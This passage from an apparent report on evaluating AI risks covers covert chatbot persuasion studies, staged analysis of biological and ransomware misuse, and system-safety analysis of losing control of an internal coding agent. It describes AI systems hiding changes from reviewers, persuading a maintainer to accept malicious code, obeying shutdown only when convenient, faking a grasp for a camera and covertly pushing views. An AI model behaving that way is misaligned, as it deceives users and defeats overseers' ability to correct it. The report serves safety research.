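Participants in these experiments had also agreed to the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. The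 covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. The conclusion fits political campaigns well. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterms that used AI chatbots to text voters and got replies from 1.7% of them. At that rate, 17,000 of every million people texted would reply. Even if every reply led to a conversation as effective as the open one in the experiment, about 3,600 people would change sides, or 0.36% of those texted. If the effect then faded as it did for Hackenburg and colleagues, about 500 of them would stay on their new side.

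The calculation is less reassuring for a company that already has people's attention. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million adult users in one country and its owner tells it to argue covertly for a policy. One percentage point is then a million people. The estimate is uncertain, because 3,160 people in three groups is a small sample for so slight an effect, and the true figure could be zero or twice as large. It also comes from one policy question rather than a vote. But an effect that is small for each user could still do serious harm to a country.

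Evidence about whole electorates is much weaker. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed many minds in the midterms, the Republicans, who bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence against an effect, since polls miss for many reasons and findings about advertisements may not apply to conversations. Tadepalli also notes that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations reached a real audience, but the report covers only those OpenAI caught.

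Measuring the effect directly would require very large polls. To detect a one-point shift between two polls with reasonable confidence, a pollster would need about 39,000 people in each, compared with about 1,000 in an ordinary national poll, and the polls would still not show whether AI caused the shift. Conversation logs might help, but companies hold them. Covert experiments on voters raise ethical problems like those that led the Zurich team to scrap its study after a public backlash. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics used by that study's agents. The UK AI Security Institute has run studies with more than 80,000 participants, but it acknowledges in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) that published cases of AI-assisted recruitment and propaganda do not show how effective such influence is.

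### Deciding which test to act on

A capability test can be enough on its own when the result is negative. If skilled testers with good tools cannot get a model to do something, the developer has little reason to recruit volunteers to see whether the public can. The finding holds only until someone gives the model better tools. A positive result can also be enough when the possible harm is severe and irreversible and the precaution is fairly easy to take, or when an AI agent's output is itself the harmful action.

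Human studies are needed when a harm depends on somebody's judgement, or when a safeguard does, as when clinicians correct the hospital's chatbot. A developer considering restrictions on political conversation with serious drawbacks would also want evidence beyond ratings of written arguments. For the same reason, trials of AI help with laboratory work compare people who have a model with people who don't.

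Evaluators should also ask how a study recruited its participants. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, in which a voter receives a message and then accepts it. An experiment that pays people to read the message measures only whether they accept it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, add that most such studies ignore whether people regard AI canvassing as legitimate, which may affect how they judge a campaign that uses it.

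### Measuring effects after release

Some failures develop only with use. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes a "calibration debt", a gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance it deserves, which grows because users seldom meet a serious failure. The article is a perspective piece with no new data, but the hospital can measure the problem it describes. Each month, staff could put 20 invented conversations with dangerously low ratings into the clinicians' queue. If clinicians correct 19 in January and 15 in June, their checking may have got worse, but with only 20 cases the drop could be chance. It would be sensible to add more cases the following month before changing the rota.

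When measuring effects on a whole region, the order of release matters more than the volume of data. If a health service introduces the chatbot in all ten of its hospitals on the same day, it will have no hospitals without the chatbot for comparison. If it starts in five chosen at random, it can check whether heart-attack patients arrive later at those hospitals than at the other five. Before the first hospital starts, the service should choose the measure, the result that would stop the rollout and the person with authority to stop it. A comparison of ten hospitals can detect only a large difference, so the service still needs the monthly checks.

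A company with 100 million users could compare two groups of 39,000, which together make up less than 0.1 percent of its users. It could give one group a new feature later than the rest and survey both, with their consent. Outside researchers rarely have that option, so regulators may have to require companies to run such comparisons or let others run them.

When an effect is visible only at scale, it is often easier to look for the hazard than for the loss. An ordinary poll would not detect the one-point shift from a covertly biased chatbot, but testers could pose as users with opposite views on the policy, hold a few hundred conversations and check whether the chatbot keeps arguing in one direction. This capability test takes little effort, but the testers must already know about the possible societal harm to know what to look for. The test would miss the bias if the chatbot targeted only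 certain users or behaved differently under test.

### Evidence that comes too late

Some people who worry about catastrophe regard the upper layers as a distraction. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argues that persuasive ability beyond that of the best humans is central to many of the earliest routes to an AI takeover. If so, election data would come too late. An average over thousands of voters is also the wrong measurement, because an AI system might need to persuade only one engineer to give it access. The objection about timing also applies to pandemics, because the first evidence of a systemic effect would be the disaster itself.

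The objection is right about outcome data, and for such harms developers should act on capability tests without waiting for more evidence. It is weaker against the other methods. Developers can study people before release, and for a takeover the relevant people are the few who approve code, grant permissions or can shut the system down. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. Developers could run controlled versions of that attempt on their own reviewers who agree to take part, and measure how often it succeeds.

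The systemic layer also includes forecasts and simulations, which evaluators can produce before release. They are the framework's least reliable tools for harms with no precedent, since nobody can check them against past cases. Evaluators can still use a forecast to identify which safeguards would have to fail together, and engineers can test those safeguards individually and in combination. A reassuring forecast should never outweigh a capability test that found a dangerous ability.

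## Tracing catastrophic misuse from intention to harm

A test that finds a dangerous ability in a model may give the developer good reason to act immediately, but it gives little idea of how likely a disaster is. A person who wants to start an epidemic, for example, needs much more than good answers to questions about viruses. In pathway analysis, the analyst lists every stage that a malicious person must complete, assesses which stages an AI system makes easier, and looks for places outside the model where somebody could stop the attempt.

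The hospital's analyst was looking for gaps that nobody had intended, whereas an attacker looks for gaps to exploit and tries another route if somebody closes the first. This behaviour is hard to anticipate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

### Dividing an attack into stages

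In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) use a seven-step chain for biological attacks, from the intention to attack, through choosing, designing and testing an agent, to turning it into a weapon and releasing it. They judge that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, could make four of these steps easier, but describe their judgements as subjective.

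An analyst has to decide how finely to divide the chain from intention to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that small stages are easier for experts to estimate and show more clearly where a safeguard would help. But a very detailed chain leaves out routes that an expert would have allowed for when judging a larger stage. Two experts may also imagine different methods for neighbouring stages, so that their combined estimate describes an attack nobody could carry out. The paper recommends leaving out stages that an attacker could skip and avoiding stages that count the same failure twice.

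A detailed chain could also help an attacker, so published versions should stay general. The invented example below has five stages and starts after someone has decided to attack. Its probabilities don't describe any real threat.

| Stage | Chance of success without AI | How AI might help | Who else could break the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and planning | 0.5 | Explains and organises published science | Journals and funders that restrict the most dangerous details |
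| Getting materials | 0.4 | Very little | Suppliers that check customers and screen orders |
| Setting up a laboratory | 0.5 | Answers questions about equipment | Sellers and landlords who report suspicions |
| Making the agent | 0.2 | Helps to explain failed experiments | Laboratory managers who vet and supervise staff |
| Releasing it | 0.5 | Helps with planning | Police and intelligence services |

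Doctors and public health agencies act after the last stage. Early detection, treatment and vaccines can greatly reduce the number of deaths, though they do not change the chance of an attack.

### Bottlenecks and small gains

If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all of them is the product of the five numbers:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%

Suppose an AI system teaches so well that everyone who uses it completes the planning stage. The chance of an attack doubles to 2%, and no further improvement at that stage can raise it. If a system instead multiplies the chance of success at every stage by 1.4, the chance of an attack rises to about 5.4%. That is slightly more than the 5% that would result if laboratory work, the hardest stage, were certain to succeed.

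Researchers disagree about which of these cases is closer to reality. According to Qureshi and colleagues, Peppin and colleagues hold that a biological tool adds meaningfully to real-world risk only if it changes the chain by itself. A common version of this argument is that the hardest stages are bottlenecks, so help with the others achieves little. Qureshi and colleagues respond by citing Sandberg and Nelson, who showed mathematically that making several steps easier raises the chance of success because it effectively shortens the chain. Sandberg and Nelson's result assumes that attackers and events follow a power law, in which small ones are common and large ones rare.

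The arithmetic supports Sandberg and Nelson if AI helps with most of the stages. A chatbot cannot deliver materials, but if it multiplies the chance of success at each of the other four stages by 1.4, the total chance rises to 3.8%. If suppliers then stop nine out of ten attempts to get materials, the total falls to 0.38%, which is lower than it was before AI. With those controls in place, the total could not exceed 4% even if AI made success at the other four stages certain. The bottleneck argument is therefore strong when a stage is well guarded and AI cannot make it easier, but weak when the stage is hard only because few people have the knowledge.

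The size of the gain at each stage matters as well as the number of stages that AI eases. Help at four stages multiplies the total by 3.8 if each gain is 40%, but by only 1.2 if each gain is 5%. The judgement that ESM3 could ease four of seven steps is consistent with both cases.

The calculation also depends on independence, which hides several things:

- People differ. If all five stages had a chance of 0.5, independence would give a total of 3%. But if half of all would-be attackers could manage every stage and the other half none, the total would be 50%. AI would then matter mainly by moving people from the second group to the first.
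- People try again. An attacker with a 0.2 chance in the laboratory has a 0.49 chance of at least one success in three attempts, which raises the total from 1% to 2.4%. A system that saves time or explains failures can therefore be dangerous even if it never improves a single attempt.
- One event can affect several stages. A way round a model's refusals may give the attacker help with all of them, while one arrest ends the whole attempt.

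### Trials with novices

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. Early studies measured it on written tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that an OpenAI evaluation of 100 people found at most a mild and statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4. An exercise at the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model.

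Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the largest trial in a real laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

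The team randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. All participants had received four hours of training in using language models before the assignment. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

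The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). A difference of one person in groups of this size is too small to show whether the models helped. The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Those who used models also succeeded at this task about six days earlier.

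Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be a moderate disadvantage or a large benefit, though they put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. Participants with language models were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

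This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about smaller effects. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also covered only part of an attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. In the invented chain, the result therefore applies at most to making the agent. A multiplier of 1.4 there would raise the total from 1% to 1.4%, and the ends of the interval would give 0.74% and 2.6%. The total would reach 5.4% only if AI helped as much at four other stages, which the trial did not test.

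The trial is another reason for caution about multiplying gains across tasks. If people with AI models were 1.4 times as likely to complete each of three independent tasks, they would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. The team's statistical model, which accounts for differences in ability between participants, gave an estimate of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

### Why computer tasks gave a different answer

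*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), also from February 2026, reported much larger effects. The study gave biology novices eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background answered many questions, alternating between using language models and working without them. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one long task each.

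Novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% without language models to over 17% with them, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that novices ignored or misused some of the good advice.

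Both studies used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain most of the difference in results. It probably comes from the tasks. A model can supply the whole answer to a written question, but in a laboratory task a person still has to handle the cells. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because video is better for teaching manual skills. The models also often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, mistakes that a novice would struggle to notice.

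In the hypothetical chain, planning already has a 0.5 chance of success, so even a threefold improvement in people's knowledge can at most double the overall chance of success. The large effect on written problems would matter much more if the main obstacle were a difficult design problem that few people could solve.

Chan and colleagues conclude from these and other studies that AI does provide uplift, but mainly in digital work. They also describe a response to the laboratory trial by other researchers, who argue that biologists overstate the importance of hands-on skill and show that newer models can give accurate guidance through an entire procedure for making a virus. A novice would need accurate guidance to succeed, but may still fail with it.

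### What stronger models may change

The models in the Active Site trial are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and there are several reasons to expect a larger effect today.

Most directly, better models make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. Hong and colleagues cite a newer system, specialised for biology, that makes far fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols. People are also getting better at using these systems. During the trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work, though those who uploaded more pictures did no better at growing cells.

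Machines may also take over some of the manual work. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA using scripts written by an OpenAI model. In another system, AI agents and a two-armed robot grew cells about as well as people did. If this becomes routine, the need for manual skill will no longer stop an attacker who has access to such equipment. Companies that rent out automated laboratories would then become an important place to check customers and their orders.

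Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Developers' biological thresholds often refer to them, but Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. An organised group can combine several people's skills. A state programme may gain little in relative terms, but a small improvement to a capable programme could do more harm than a large improvement for an amateur. An insider at a laboratory already has materials and equipment, which removes two stages from the invented chain.

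The 1.4 figure therefore applies to novices using mid-2025 models, and an analyst in late 2026 should expect the current figure to be higher. How much higher is unknown and cannot be determined from benchmark scores, because the mid-2025 models also scored well on benchmarks.

### Designing a better trial

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not support, and because research communities use it for different questions. Trial designers should instead name the people, the task, the AI system and the comparison.

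Choosing a comparison group is becoming harder. Active Site blocked AI tools for its internet-only group, but four of the group's 76 members still reported using some. A comparison with the internet alone measures what language models add in general. A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know what it adds beyond the older models attackers can already download, so the comparison group should have those models.

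Active Site's trial would also have needed about 340 people in each group, more than four times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 10%. Few organisations could pay that many people for eight weeks, and the models would be out of date before the results appeared.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) suggests that small trials can also be useful for watching how people work with AI. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day task. Three of the five with a ChatGPT model completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. Ten people are too few to show whether the model helped, and staff assisted anyone who got stuck, but observation still exposed faults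 in the guidance. An early version of the set-up, which used video and speech, repeatedly gave people instructions to press a red button on machines that had none.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the task into segments so that a person who fails one can still attempt the next. This would reduce a problem in the Active Site trial, where some tasks were open only to people who had completed others. The task should also be hard enough that most people without AI fail, or the trial cannot detect any benefit from AI. If no safe task is that hard, the designers can shorten the time allowed or mislabel some samples and see who notices. Romero-Severson and colleagues also want designers to describe the attacker they have in mind before choosing a measure of success, because speed might matter for one attacker and the quantity produced for another.

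### A worked estimate for cyberattack

Cyberattacks are much better documented than biological attacks. They happen every day, victims answer surveys about their losses, and the American organisation MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Quantitative models of AI misuse are still rare, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of an expert workshop, describes only a few publications as their foundation.

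The nine models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) are the most detailed. Each multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the cost of a successful attempt. One covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, steal their data, lock their files and demand a ransom. The inputs below are for a world without useful AI.

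| Input | Best estimate | Plausible range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 | A share of an assumed total of 700 criminal affiliates |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Staff time, past victims and the income a group needs |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Varies by stage | Nine stages multiplied together |
| Average ransom paid | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 | A 30% chance of paying about $550,000 |
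| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million | A survey of companies |

The last two rows add up to about $0.8 million, so the expected damage is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The hardest stages are running malicious code on the victim's system (50% chance of success), getting in (60%) and spreading through the network (65%). The other six have chances between 70% and 90%. No stage is very difficult, but about 15 of every 16 attempts fail at one of the nine.

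The inputs are less certain than they look in a table. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often hide attacks, so the number of attempts is largely inferred. One of the three calculations behind the figure of 200 divides known successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%. The model later multiplies attempts by a success rate, so an error in one estimate can carry over into the other.

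To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked experts what an attacker could do with a system that solved particular tasks in two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine human experts gave estimates for the ransomware risk model, and a language model playing five different specialists gave them for all nine risk models. With the best AI available in October 2025, the simulated specialists' estimates gave a most likely figure of $103 million for this kind of ransomware, with a range from about $9 million to $1.7 billion.

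The closeness of $102 million and $103 million does not show that AI makes no difference, because the first is a product of best guesses and the second is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. The human experts also expected a much larger increase than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times larger. Estimated damage rose with current AI in seven of the nine models and fell in the other two, apparently because the simulated specialists thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers.

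Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the models' exact numbers. The models are more useful for comparing actions and finding disagreements. Halving the chance that an attacker spreads through a company's network would save about $51 million a year under the baseline estimate, and an expert who doubts that figure can identify the input that produces it. The simulated specialists repeatedly named divided networks and offline backups as obstacles that AI could not remove, and companies can adopt both without waiting for AI developers to act.

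The method will be harder to use for catastrophes. Ransomware groups leave thousands of cases a year to check estimates against, but there may be no past cases of a biological attack that kills thousands. A period without attacks gives only an upper limit on their rate. If no attack of a certain kind had happened in 30 years, the true rate could still be about one every ten years. The method must also use benchmark tasks as proxies for skills they barely test, and there is no agreed benchmark score for estimating whether someone can run a laboratory.

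### Safeguards outside the model

One argument for safeguards outside AI models is that those inside them are unreliable. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with language models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Specialised biological models present a further problem because developers often publish them, and a published model cannot be recalled. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading biological tools, which found that 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Developers can leave dangerous data out of the training set, but in one case other researchers restored part of the missing ability by training the published model further.

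Screening of DNA orders is the best-known outside safeguard. Whatever software an attacker uses to design a sequence, somebody has to make the physical molecule, and commercial suppliers do much of this work. They can check who is ordering and whether the sequence resembles a known hazard. Chan and colleagues warn that AI can weaken this safeguard by producing sequences that work like a known hazard but look different. Laboratories can also increasingly make DNA on their own machines, so customer checks need to extend to equipment.

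Screening by only some suppliers can give almost no protection against an attacker who tries several. If two-thirds of suppliers screen orders and stop 90% of dangerous ones, a buyer who picks a supplier at random is 60% less likely to get materials. But a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen is just as likely to get them as before. Regulators therefore reduce risk more by getting the last few suppliers to screen than by improving screening at those that already do it well. Insiders can also avoid screening by taking materials from a laboratory that has already passed the checks.

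Unlike the other safeguards, detection and medical response work whichever route the attacker took. Hospitals that recognise an unusual illness early and factories that can produce a vaccine quickly also help in natural epidemics, so a health ministry can justify paying for them even if it thinks an AI-assisted attack is unlikely.

### Excuses and delays

Critics have good reason to worry that pathway analysis will excuse developers. A developer can say that its model only explains published science and that suppliers should check their customers, while a supplier can reply that the knowledge was the dangerous part. Each may assume that the other has dealt with the problem, like the developer and deployer of the chatbot that recommended ibuprofen. A developer that maps its own pathway might also include one supposedly impossible stage and conclude that nothing its model does could lead to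 harm.

Safeguards elsewhere do not excuse a developer from adding its own, because the probabilities multiply, and halving the chance at one stage halves the total even if somebody else has already halved another. Unlike a supplier, a developer whose model reliably refuses can remove its help from every stage at which an attacker would have used it, and a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can correct a weak safeguard in days. When a developer relies on an outside safeguard, the analyst should ask who runs it, how often it works now, and what the developer will do if it fails. An outside expert should check the stage that supposedly makes the attack impossible. For the cyber models, Murray and colleagues tested one of their own reviewers by secretly changing three of twelve estimates, and the reviewer objected to all three.

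The objection about time is harder to answer. A government may need years to pass a screening law and persuade other countries to follow, and building disease surveillance and vaccine factories is no faster. Developers release stronger models every few months. An analyst should therefore enter each safeguard at its present strength, which for a planned law is zero. In the invented chain, screening that stopped nine in ten attempts would reduce the chance of an attack from 3.8% to 0.38%, but if it starts in three years, the chance stays at 3.8% until then. Developers' own safeguards have to make up the difference in the meantime, including a decision not to publish a model that nobody could later withdraw. Governments should start on the slow safeguards before a trial shows large uplift, because by then an attacker could have the same model.

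## Analysing loss of control as a failure of the whole system

Loss of control is the hardest test for safety methods that engineers developed in industries with long accident records and machinery that does not resist its operators. An AI system that escapes its overseers' control may already be running inside the organisation that built it and may be working against them, whereas a person planning a biological attack has to get past suppliers, laboratory managers and the police. No loss-of-control catastrophe has happened, so analysts have no accident reports to learn from.

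The methods fit well in one respect, because Leveson's theory already treats accidents as failures of control. Barrett and colleagues, who used STPA to list causes of loss of control, repeat a distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, an AI system undermines its overseers, for example by hiding a change from its reviewers. In passive loss of control, people stop overseeing the system in any meaningful way, for example by approving its changes without reading them.

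### A coding agent inside its own developer

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three system-safety methods to an AI agent that writes code for the company that built it. They chose this setting because such an agent may be able to change the company's software and infrastructure, and perhaps the systems that train and test later models. They define loss of control in terms of those changes, which people must be able to audit, halt and reverse.

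The team pieced together this generic company from developers' published safety documents, legislation and research. They assumed it already had sensible safeguards, including restricted access, automated monitoring and human review of code, and looked for what could still go wrong.

They used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to examine the plan for running the system. An analyst asks whether each controller gets information back, whether somebody holds each safety responsibility, and whether controllers who share a task coordinate. Developers do not publish a single plan of this kind, so the team wrote one from the public documents. It yielded 21 control relationships and about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The documents described technical safeguards in some detail but were much thinner on governance. Four control actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

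- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, and writing the quarterly summaries that Californian law requires;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting use of the model when confidence in it falls;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

The documents also do not identify who writes the rules that their mechanisms enforce on the agent. If nobody looks after a list of permitted actions, it can grow one reasonable exception at a time, and a reviewer who judges each change separately will not notice how long it has become.

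The team found a similar imbalance in decisions about deployment. An executive in charge of safety may authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but no named person has matching authority to cut that use back. The team's own table slightly qualifies this finding, since the same executive can restrict the scope of deployment when deciding whether to scale up. The documents do not specify who would pull back a model that staff already rely on, or what information would prompt that person to act.

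These findings cover only the public record, and companies may well have named the right people internally. The omission matters most where the law imposes the duty, because outsiders should then be able to check who performs it.

Carlucci and colleagues used STPA, the method applied earlier to the hospital chatbot, and mapped three controllers: an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent itself. One unsafe control action is that the oversight team stops the agent too late. The team might recognise the danger at once but need approval from a slow committee, or the warning might sit in a queue. Suppose an agent makes a change every two minutes and a person sees the alert after an hour. By then the agent has made 30 more changes, and other software may depend on some of them, even though every part has worked as designed. The researchers derive a requirement that the company slow the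 agent down, or hold back its output, whenever it works faster than its overseers can follow.

A language model drafted a list of about 250 causes of unsafe actions, and the team checked them. Another copy of the model grouped the causes into about 30 types. The team warn that this process may have skewed which causes they considered.

### Safeguards that drift although nothing breaks

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), starts from ordinary work. An analyst lists the activities that keep a system going, works out how each affects the others, and asks whether normal variation in several of them could combine into a dangerous result. Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities, from giving the agent a task to setting company policy, and found four patterns:

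- Controls loosen together. Staff grant exceptions, delete alert rules that have never caught anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each step is sensible, but the same pressures push all the safeguards in the same direction.
- The company replaces the model overnight, while its monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
- Code and tests written by the agent accumulate until reviewers use them as the standard for judging its next piece of work, including any bias they contain.
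- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently.

An invented example shows how much the first pattern could matter. Suppose four independent safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous changes, so 1 in 10,000 gets past all four. If each safeguard drifts until it misses 20%, 16 in 10,000 get through, yet a manager who looked at any one safeguard would see that it still catches 80% of dangerous changes. Real safeguards are less independent, because the same people set the rules for all of them.

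*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies the term "normalization of deviance", from research on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, to this kind of drift. A practice that breaks a safety norm comes to seem normal because people repeat it and no disaster follows. Mature industries built up their norms over decades, often after accidents, but AI developers have few settled norms against which to measure drift.

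The four patterns are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of them occurs. FRAM requires analysts to watch people work, but the team had only published accounts of how the work should be done. They also dropped two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software maintenance. Only developers have the data to show whether the patterns occur, so the team want auditors to receive regular figures on how the safeguards perform.

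### Losses from the developer's point of view

The study lists six losses, none of which involves deaths: intellectual property, ethical and safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and control over the company's own infrastructure and code. Carlucci and colleagues accept that this list appears to understate the stakes, but argue that society is a separate, higher-level stakeholder and that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements.

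Because of this choice, if an agent left the company's code alone but damaged a hospital's computers, the analysis would count the harm only as damage to the company's reputation, legal trouble or broken policies. It would treat switching off every agent as a precaution as a loss of revenue, without weighing that loss against harm to the public. A second analysis could solve this by drawing the boundary around the company and its regulator, treating the company as something to be controlled, and starting from losses that the public would name. The STAMP-based work by Barrett and colleagues does not fill this gap, because it leaves out management and regulators, as well as malicious people and interactions among several AI agents.

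### When the agent works against its overseers

FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately evades its safeguards violates that assumption. The drift calculation also stops applying, because its figure of 16 in 10,000 is for mistakes that occur at random. An agent that can find the one kind of change that all four safeguards miss will get it through every time.

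STPA works better because an analyst can give the agent its own goal in the analysis. In one scenario from Barrett and colleagues, an AI system obeys commands only when they support or do not interfere with its goals. A shutdown that depends on the agent's cooperation is therefore not a reliable safeguard. But analysts can list only the strategies that they or their AI assistants think of, and a more capable system might find others.

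Barrett and colleagues note that STPA already deals with cases where a weaker intelligence controls a stronger one, such as a chief executive in charge of thousands of employees. They concede that an AI system may differ in its speed, how hard it pursues a goal, and how widely it can deceive. The comparison also depends on employees having separate interests, so that some will refuse to join a plot or will report it. Someone overseeing a thousand copies of one model cannot count on that.

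These scenarios also cannot be given credible probabilities. The ransomware estimates in the previous section relied on an agreed list of attack stages and many past cases. Carlucci and colleagues found that loss of control has no established breakdown into stages and no catastrophic precedents, and that tests of how models are inclined to behave are immature. The absence of catastrophes so far is weak evidence about the next model, because earlier models were less capable. The team therefore do not rank their hazards. A company that can make only a few fixes could begin with those that help whether or not the agent is hostile, such as naming the person who can pause the agent.

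Korzekwa raises a different problem, timing. Under what he calls the product safety model, a developer builds a system, tests it, and then releases it or sends it back for more work. Korzekwa thinks this fails for advanced AI for two reasons. First, behaviour in testing is a poor guide to behaviour afterwards. For example, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Second, an advanced system might gain influence outside its test environment before anyone decides to release it. Korzekwa accepts that product-style rules may still be useful alongside others, especially early on.

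The coding-agent study partly answers this objection because it covers a model that the public may never use. But it focuses on an agent that staff already use, and Barrett and colleagues cover only the operating phase. An analysis that addressed Korzekwa's point would also map who can halt a training run, what they can observe while it continues, and what the model can access during that time.

### Known warnings and normal accidents

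Other critics doubt that loss of control should be a category at all. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues reject treating risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, especially when this draws attention away from how people, organisations and machines produce harm together. They argue that people knew about the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger but did not act on them. A few engineers repeatedly warned against launching Challenger in temperatures below the rockets' design range, but pressure at NASA and its contractor prevailed. When an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, the risk department changed its model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

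Developers can learn from this history that permission to raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand which concerns will stop the work. A company cannot make that agreement if nobody clearly has the power to pause a model.

Past disasters are a weaker reason to set loss of control aside. Researchers are already warning about it, and if disasters tend to follow ignored warnings, that is a reason to listen. The Challenger engineers had a stated temperature limit, but warnings about AI takeover are usually less definite. System-level analysis could help by turning a general fear into a specific limit that somebody can breach. Hindsight is also a problem, because investigators who start from a disaster will often find that someone predicted it, but they seldom count the warnings in organisations where nothing went wrong.

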